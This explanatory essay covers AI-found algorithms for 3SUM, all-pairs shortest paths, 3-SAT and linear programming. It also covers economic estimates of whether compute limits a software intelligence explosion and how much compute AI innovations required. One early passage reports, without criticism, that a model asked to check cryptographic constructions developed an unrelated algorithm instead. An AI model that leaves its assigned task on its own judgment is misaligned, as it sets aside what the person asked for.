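In autumn 2026 AI systems found algorithms in a very different way. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and many researchers assumed that nobody ever would. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier. The draft gives little evidence for this belief beyond many people's failed attempts.

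Claude found a way to do both. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and extends the result, with running times that grow as n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Both running times follow from one new algorithm for multiplying thin matrices.

Let X be an N × D matrix and Y a D × N matrix, where D is much smaller than N. Their product XY has N² entries, but suppose we want only N²/√D of them. Computing these one at a time takes about N²√D operations, because each is a sum of D products. Fast matrix multiplication takes slightly more than N² operations, because it computes every entry. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 operations, which is less than one per entry of the full product.

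The new algorithm starts from an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications. Like Strassen's, this identity can be applied to blocks within blocks, which produces a tree of ever smaller products. The algorithm skips every branch that contributes to no wanted entry. Each wanted entry depends on many of the smallest products at the ends of the branches, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that it shares all but one of them with other entries. These shared products overlap so much that the wanted entries together need only a small part of the tree.

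The step from thin matrices to 3SUM and APSP was already in the literature. Complexity theorists had found reductions, procedures that convert one problem into another, to show that if 3SUM and APSP were hard, many other problems were too. The same reductions now turn one fast algorithm into dozens, but they preserve only part of the improvement. The exponent for an intermediate problem about triangles in networks falls by 0.0017, and the exponent for 3SUM falls by half that amount and the one for APSP by a third.

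An Anthropic employee had asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed the algorithm instead, with no further human input. The discovery took 16 million output tokens, or pieces of words. The size of the model is not public, but if each token took two trillion operations, the total was about 3 × 10¹⁹. A single AI chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 30 hours. Even if the true total is a hundred times higher, the chip would need 3,000 hours, the same as 30 of AlphaEvolve's most compute-intensive evaluations.

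The account of the discovery mentions no test runs of the algorithm, though it is unclear whether the model ran small programs as it worked. Timing experiments would not have helped, because the improvement is far too small to measure at any problem size a computer can handle. The result is instead supported by a proof, which Anthropic also had a model write in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Checking a proof also takes compute, but one check covers problems of every size.

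The count of 16 million tokens understates what the discovery required, because it covers only the successful session and the employee was investigating several open problems. The model also relied on decades of human work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried and failed to adapt other matrix identities in a similar way. When public Claude models later received notes on one such attempt from 2023, along with Don Coppersmith's 1982 paper based on Schönhage's identity, they found the crucial steps in about an hour. Without the notes, they failed in three attempts each. Persistence in combining known ideas therefore seems to have been what was missing. Computers of the 1980s would have been fast enough for everything except running the model.

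Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a similar discovery. In 3-SAT, a form of Boolean satisfiability, each condition involves three true-or-false variables, as in "x or y or not z". With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try, and the best earlier algorithms took about 1.31ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm must take at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 1. The new algorithm, which can also count the solutions, refutes it because its running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. The paper's statement about its origin, like the one for 3SUM, mentions no numerical tests. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announces the same refutation and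 calls the manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

OpenAI's model then solved two problems about linear programming, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 can solve every linear program in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the problem's size. But that size includes the number of digits in the data, so coefficients with more digits could require more steps. The model's new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

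The other result concerns the simplex method, which walks from corner to corner along edges. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that many mathematicians worked together online in 2010 on whether a reasonably short walk always exists between any two corners. OpenAI's model proved that one does not always exist. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose how much computing time this took or how far people steered the model, so the computing time and human guidance behind it can't be compared with those behind Anthropic's results.

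### From a proof to a faster solver

None of these proofs makes a practical program faster by itself. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves 1.6% of the work on an input of a billion numbers. Halving the work would require an input of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", make this much worse. The simplest version of their theorem for thin matrices requires N to be at least D¹⁸. Even with D = 4, the smallest value it allows, each matrix has at least 69 billion rows or columns.

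Fedorenko's proof for multigrid also came with a discouragingly large constant, but a five-second test would have shown that the method was far better than its bound. A similar test can't show that the new 3SUM algorithm is practical in its present form, because the gain would be negligible even if the constant were 1. Somebody has to find a better exponent first, which again requires reasoning.

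That may happen quickly. By 17 November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different algorithm for 3SUM with whole numbers. It also beat the conjectured limit for finding any odd number of values, five or more, that add up to zero, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to do. Simpler methods tend to have smaller constants, though a simple proof does not guarantee a fast program.

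The 3-SAT result is also far from practical use. The exponent in 2^o(n) might grow only slightly more slowly than n. If it were n / log₂(log₂ n), a problem with 1,000 variables would still take about 10⁹¹ steps. Existing SAT solvers handle many industrial problems with millions of variables because these problems have structure that the worst case lacks. Developers would have to test whether any of the new algorithm's ideas help on such problems.

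For linear programming, the main benefit of the new algorithm hardly matters in ordinary software, which stores every number with about sixteen digits. Huiberts is similarly cautious about the Hirsch result, because the smallest counterexample has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions and practical simplex programs shift the constraints slightly rather than moving strictly from corner to corner. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts takes polynomial time.

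Theory has changed linear programming software before, however. Khachiyan's method was too slow to compete with simplex, but it showed that polynomial time was possible. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a polynomial method that was also fast in practice, and methods derived from it are now standard in commercial solvers. The strongly polynomial algorithm would need similar development to become usable. Programmers would first count its operations at realistic sizes, which they can do largely on paper, as George did for nested dissection. They would then check whether rounding errors spoil a method designed for exact arithmetic, and compare it with tuned commercial solvers on hundreds of real problems. Bixby's comparison of CPLEX versions could take up to 643 days on one machine, so this last stage could require far more experiment compute than the discovery.

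A matrix multiplication algorithm can have a much lower proven exponent and still not be used in practice. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes an algorithm with an exponent of at most 9/4, far below the 2.792 of AlphaEvolve's scheme. But numerical libraries mostly still use the schoolbook method, because it suits the hardware and has a small constant factor.

Theory and computer search can also work together. Alman and Vassilevska Williams propose a computer search for identities that would work better in their algorithm than Schönhage's identity, and cite AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve as examples of how to do it. Researchers can use the theory to decide which properties to look for, such as few non-zero coefficients, and a program can check each candidate identity in a fraction of a second.

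## Economic estimates of how far researchers can replace compute in AI research

Economists have used prices, staff numbers and rates of progress to estimate how far extra researchers could make up for a fixed supply of experiments. They use these data because outsiders have no count of everything an AI company's researchers do, whereas Anthropic could count the tokens that went into the 3SUM algorithm.

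### The bottleneck argument as a formula

Automation could greatly enlarge the research staff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. If a model as good as a top researcher needed no more tokens than that a day, OpenAI could run 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

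Sceptics answer that these researchers would soon be waiting for compute to run their experiments, and that each new idea would take more experiments than the last. Better experimental design would help only until every experiment was well designed.

Economists make this argument precise with a production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r).

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today, so K = L = 1 gives Y = 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at present, and r measures how easily one input can replace the other.

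To see what r means, suppose a company pays a wage w for labour and a price p for compute. To keep its costs down, it buys both until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount to Y. This gives

K/L = [(a / (1 − a)) × (w / p)]^(1/(1 − r)).

The exponent 1/(1 − r) is the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.7 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company uses 0.7% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

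If compute is fixed at K = 1, a = 0.5 and r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/r). For r = −0.2 this is 2⁵ = 32, so even unlimited labour could make progress only 32 times faster than today. At r = 0 the formula divides by zero, but as r approaches 0 it approaches K^a × L^(1−a). With K = 1 and a = 0.5 this is √L, which grows without limit as L increases.

| r | Elasticity | Pace with 2 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
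|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

### Borrowing an estimate from manufacturing

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, applied this formula in a post that Forethought quotes. Epoch knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used the figure of about 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval had found between labour and capital in US manufacturing. It concluded that a software-only acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

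Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, was unsure how Epoch reached that figure, but he reconstructed the argument from the limit on how fast progress can go. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to r = −0.4 and a maximum of about six times today's pace. As the pace nears that maximum, extra labour stops helping, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows progress. Other economic estimates of r run from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to maximums between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

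Davidson thinks such estimates are weak evidence about AI research because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only by a factor of about two. In the table, doubling labour gives a predicted pace of 1.38 if r = −0.4 and 1.41 if r = 0, a difference that would be hard to detect in messy economic data. With a million times the labour, the predictions are 5.6 and 1,000. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give higher values of r, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever they have most of. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

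The manufacturing data also cover only increases in the number of workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median estimate was six times faster. These are guesses from a small sample, but the manufacturing estimates leave out the effect of better researchers entirely.

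A more fundamental objection is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. K should therefore be the number of experiments, which grows along with L. Doubling both inputs doubles Y whatever the value of r, so the ceiling disappears.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs, matter. If each takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its algorithms are. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Also, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did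 not slow down. This is good evidence against the extreme view that researchers are useless without more such experiments. It doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck, because rapid growth in the number of researchers might have concealed one.

Davidson also points out that, in the formula, a bottleneck in any one part of research limits overall progress. In practice there may be several routes to better AI, such as better experimental design or better software for using an existing model, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck.

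Finally, Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour. For example, they could optimise every piece of software and stop unpromising experiments early. Davidson therefore puts r between −0.2 and 0. But this is a judgement about the quantity in dispute, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

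The essay says that values of r within this range make little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, but in its table a thousandfold increase already gives a pace of 10 or 32, depending on r. The essay also treats the weight a as less important and fixes it at 0.5, although the ceiling, a^(1/r), depends on it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of AI research spending goes on compute, which suggests a = 2/3 if markets are competitive. The ceiling then falls from 32 to 7.6 for r = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 for r = −0.4.

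Overall, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software alone multiplies effective training compute by at least 100,000 in less than a year. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, starting in 2014 for DeepMind and later for the others, and ending in 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of compute and the amount of research compute. They then applied the cost-minimising rule above, which implies that the elasticity is above 1 if compute per employee rises by more than 1% when wages rise by 1% relative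 to the price of compute.

They did this in two ways. The compute version uses research compute as the input, as the formula does. The near-frontier version instead uses the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant. The constant allows for extrapolation from smaller runs. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. The constant doesn't affect the estimated elasticity as long as it stays fixed.

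| Data | Elasticity, compute version | Elasticity, near-frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity of 2.58 means r = 0.61, so labour replaces compute easily and there is no ceiling on what adding labour can achieve. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

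Both results come from the same history, in which labour's share of research spending fell between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so the companies were spending a growing share on an input whose relative price was falling, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the price of compute falls tenfold and the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment 1% as large as that run costs a hundred times as much as before. If the input is near-frontier experiments rather than compute, the companies were spending a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

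Whether an explosion is plausible depends on which version is used. With an elasticity above 1, progress accelerates if AI researchers multiply faster than ideas become harder to find. With an elasticity below 1, the model produces an explosion only if improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. Human researchers alone would then eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

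Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The compute version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, which instead fell from 2.58 to −0.10. It is also less robust than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 in the last row is below 1, though not significantly. Taken literally, 0.89 would mean a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace when a = 0.5.

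The near-frontier version has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Training compute is an explanatory variable, and the outcome, research compute per employee, is now a third of training compute per employee. Relative prices can therefore explain only changes in the number of employees. This version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that fit comes from having training compute on both sides.

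The staff and wage data are weak too, because the staff numbers include people who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Work published in 2026 still relies on these estimates. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way.

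### Returns to research effort

Even if labour can replace compute, progress accelerates only if better AI adds research effort faster than ideas become harder to find. The usual model is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ,

where A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. A λ below 1 means that doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort. When progress is steady, it equals the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If effort grows fourfold while efficiency grows eightfold, the returns are 3/2 = 1.5.

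Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and research needs no experiments. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, estimates the returns for several kinds of software, including two from the history of numerical algorithms. The table adds later estimates by Ho and Whitfill and by Tadepalli. The ranges are 90% intervals, except those for chess and the cost of running AI models, which are 95% intervals.

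| Software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| SAT solvers | above 1 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | above 1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | above 1 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Training language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an estimate of 0.32 for the whole US economy. Returns in software seem unusually high.

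The figures for SAT solvers and linear programming deserve little weight, however. The speedups come from comparisons of old and new solvers by Fichte's and Koch's teams, which give only an average rate of progress over about twenty years. Epoch AI describes the method as updating a vague initial estimate with a single data point. The method measures effort by the number of people publishing on the subject, which may miss much of the work at commercial solver companies. It also does not account for growth in the computing power used for testing, which solver developers depended on heavily.

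Chess has the best data. Developers of the open-source program Stockfish test each proposed change and record how much it improves the program's rating. Epoch AI converted these improvements into equivalent amounts of extra computing time. It measured effort by the number of tests and estimated returns of 0.83, which means that doubling the tests goes with a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency, slightly too little to sustain acceleration. Because it is based on tests, the estimate reflects returns to experiments more than returns to thinking.

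Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to show what returns above 1 would mean. Averaged over computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. At these values, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 = 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 8.5 doublings, the growth rate is ten times higher. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens after about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace then takes five weeks.

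### Returns when experiment compute is fixed

That calculation leaves out experiments. Ho and Whitfill add them in a technical appendix, using the case r = 0, in which compute imposes no ceiling. With two thirds of the weight on compute, effective research effort is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3). If K is fixed and L grows in proportion to A, effort grows only as A^(1/3). The returns therefore fall to a third, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are then below 1.

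This result makes an explosion look less likely than Davidson's essay does. Davidson thinks returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion when r = 0, so only a ceiling could prevent one. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, progress would fizzle out even without a ceiling, although the top of their range for language models, 3.21, would still give 1.07. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also assumes fixed compute for experiments. According to Tadepalli, its range for the returns is 0.4 to 3.6, which is compatible with either outcome.

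The reduction to a third assumes that better algorithms don't lower the amount of compute the necessary experiments require. If they do, K grows with A, and the returns keep their full value. So this calculation, like the choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow with the largest training runs.

The historical estimates may also be too high. Compute grew rapidly in the years they cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have needed larger machines. In Tadepalli's calculation, the efficiency of running AI models grows at 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and research staff at 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07. Counting experiment compute as an input, as Ho and Whitfill do, raises input growth to 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.80. *Estimating Idea Production* adds that dividing one growth rate by another in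 this way probably overstated the returns substantially in chess. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, so the true returns could be higher.

Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while uncertainty about the elasticity of substitution accounts for only 2%. That elasticity describes how well AI researchers can replace human ones, so the 2% does not measure the compute bottleneck.

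AI companies already have some of the missing data. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring the companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research.

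## How large an experiment AI research needs

Economic data have not settled whether AI researchers need experiments that grow with the largest training runs. Another way to find out is to estimate how much compute researchers used to develop individual innovations.

### A catalogue of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison, and added up the results. Barnett also lists the speed of the hardware where the papers report it.

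| Innovation | Year | Operations | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into pieces of words | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer, the design behind today's language models | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's data among many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, which reduces memory traffic | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
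| DeepSeekMoE, a way to use only part of the model for each word | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | not given |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not given |

A chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about 37 hours. The experiments on multi-token prediction would take the same chip 41 years, or a thousand such chips 15 days.

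Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to test. Most of these speed up a calculation without changing it mathematically, so a few training steps are enough to test them, but the test often requires a large cluster. One needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s, the Nvidia chips that companies used to train many of the leading models of 2024.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, especially since researchers could run fewer tests or run their chips for longer.

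However, the innovations that fit under the GPT-2 cap are mostly old. If GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, eight of the ten innovations from before 2020 fit, but none of the eight from 2024 do. The result for eight H100s is probably too favourable, because the catalogue lists hardware for only 23 innovations, and 11 of the other 13 took more than 5 × 10²¹ operations.

Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4). Cheaper hardware cannot explain this growth, since computing per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year. The training compute of notable AI models grew faster, at 4.1-fold a year. At these rates, the typical published experiment would become eleven times smaller relative to the models' training runs over five years. This is evidence against the view that experiments must grow in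 proportion to training runs, at least for published research.

The catalogue has serious gaps. Published papers leave out most failed ideas and preliminary runs. If nine ideas fail for each one that works, and each failure takes as much compute as a success, the true total is ten times the reported one. But researchers with plenty of chips may have used more than they needed, so the figures don't show the minimum. Barnett also couldn't include innovations that companies keep secret, and chose to exclude everything after pretraining. DeepSeek's habit of citing its own work skews the sample too, since it developed five of the 17 innovations listed for its model.

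### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's count gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure each innovation's value by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one.

They began with ablations on a small modern Transformer. In each one, they replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Most components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. If the separate gains multiplied, including the one from the Transformer design itself, the total would be 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. The changes made since 2017 gave 1.3 together, compared with a predicted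 3.5. Several of these changes probably fix the same problem, such as unstable training, so each adds little once another is in place.

The team then compared models of different sizes. Before the Transformer, researchers often used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer can look back at every earlier word directly. The table shows the Transformer's gain over the LSTM.

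| Training compute (operations) | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ | 7.9 | measured |
| About 3 × 10¹⁶ | 29 | measured |
| Typical of 2017 | 77 | extrapolated |
| 1.3 × 10²², typical of 2023 | 1,309 | extrapolated |

The last figure includes a 3.7-fold gain from a better rule for choosing a model's size, which researchers adopted in 2022. All the other innovations the team counted multiply the gain by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the new sizing rule account for 88% of the progress.

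Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers what would have happened if training runs had not grown. With the actual growth in compute, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, they would have become only 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain would still have come from the switch to Transformers. These figures appear to come from an earlier version of the study, which covered the years up to 2025.

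As with multigrid, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only some of their parts for each word. The models' efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because the team assumes that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every size.

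Davidson argues that this problem hardly affects AI companies' own figures, because they probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods. In an invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. Measured at the 2025 scale, they would be 2.5 times as efficient. One year's growth in compute therefore inflates the estimate by a third, whereas growth since 2017 inflated the comparison with LSTMs more than a hundredfold.

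The size of the long-run effect is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the study estimated gains at up to 10²³ operations from experiments of at most 10¹⁸, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better settings might have improved the LSTMs, since they found little earlier work on scaling these models. But the study may have understated scale dependence for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain kept growing with scale.

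Better training data may matter more than any of these changes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a gain of 12 and better models a gain of 3.7, measured on ten fairly easy tests. Small experiments can therefore detect large improvements in data, but the data that works best in them may not be best for a large model.

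Researchers also disagree about how much the smaller changes to training methods have mattered. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the new sizing rule, few changes to the core algorithm have mattered much since the Transformer. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, gives counterexamples from open models, including the optimiser Muon, which alone gives a roughly twofold gain.

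### Discovering an improvement and profiting from it

If the most valuable innovations show their value only in large runs, a shortage of compute could keep researchers from discovering them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest advances so far needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that they account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

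Josephson's team tested several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Three innovations that help at every scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5. Josephson cites gains of 10 to 50 at large scale for the Transformer, which the team did not test. The experiments show that some useful innovations work in small models, but they provide little evidence about how much compute it took to discover the innovations with the largest gains.

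Critics replied that Josephson's main examples (the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention) all first appeared in papers whose final runs took around 10¹⁹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations is ten million times larger. Barnett's figure for the Transformer and the measurements by Gundlach's team both support the critics. The Transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern chip could in principle perform in under four seconds.

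Multi-query attention is the only innovation that Josephson's team both tested and classed as dependent on compute. It gave no gain in training, but its purpose is to save memory when the model is in use. As a Transformer generates text, it stores numbers about every earlier word for each of its "attention heads", the components that draw on earlier text. With 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and two sets of 128 numbers per head, it stores 1.3 million numbers per word. At two bytes each, a text of 8,000 words takes 21 gigabytes. In multi-query attention, the heads in a layer share one pair of these sets, so the same text takes 0.33 gigabytes. Anyone could have calculated this saving on paper, as George did for nested dissection, and then used experiments to check that sharing doesn't make the model much worse.

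Validating an idea takes more compute than discovering it. For example, OpenAI researchers used about 6.6 × 10²² operations to develop a way to train models to fill in missing text. When DeepSeek adopted the method, it used another 8.6 × 10²² operations to check that it worked. Companies have good reason to check a method before committing to an expensive training run, but they do so after somebody has had the idea and found it promising.

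Benefiting from an improvement can require even more compute. A company with only enough compute for tiny models would have gained a factor of about 8 from the Transformer, while one training models at 2023 scale would have gained a factor of more than a thousand. Companies that already do very large training runs would get most of this benefit even if their compute stopped growing.

Scale can still help with discovery. Forethought observes that even a badly implemented Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. If a poor implementation lost nine tenths of the benefit, the Transformer would look slightly worse than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations but 130 times better at 1.3 × 10²². With less compute, researchers have to be more careful to recognise a good idea.

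The hardest ideas to discover with small models are those that don't improve small models at all. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a technique behind today's reasoning models, may be an example. It rewards a model for correct attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed. In a thousand attempts, a small model that solves a problem once in a million tries will almost certainly produce nothing to reward, while a larger one that solves it once in a hundred will produce about ten correct answers. Forethought thinks this technique probably depends strongly on scale but knows of no conclusive measurements. Even so, researchers can start each test from a large model the company has already trained, without repeating its pretraining.

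Josephson accepts that researchers with good judgement can find many improvements without constantly testing at the largest scale. But leading companies now call experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s "small", and Josephson thinks these mid-sized experiments give them an advantage over everyone else. Barnett's figures for 2024 are consistent with this view, which is weaker than the claim that important ideas need near-frontier runs.

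### Predicting large runs from small ones

To use small experiments well, researchers need a way to extrapolate from them. The usual tool is a scaling law, such as

loss = E + a × C^(−b),

where C is training compute and E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Researchers fit E, a and b to a series of small runs. For their Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that E is 1.9 and b is about 0.093. At 10¹⁵ operations the loss was 5.3, or 3.4 above the minimum. A thousand times more compute should multiply that excess by 1000^(−0.093) = 0.53, which gives a predicted loss of 3.7.

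Scaling laws can also predict how an innovation's gain will change with scale. Suppose the excess loss falls with compute C as C^(−p) for a new method and C^(−q) for an old one. To match the new method, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(p/q), so the gain, which is the ratio of the old method's compute to the new one's, is proportional to C^(p/q − 1). The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and it grows by a fixed factor with every tenfold increase in compute if p is larger.

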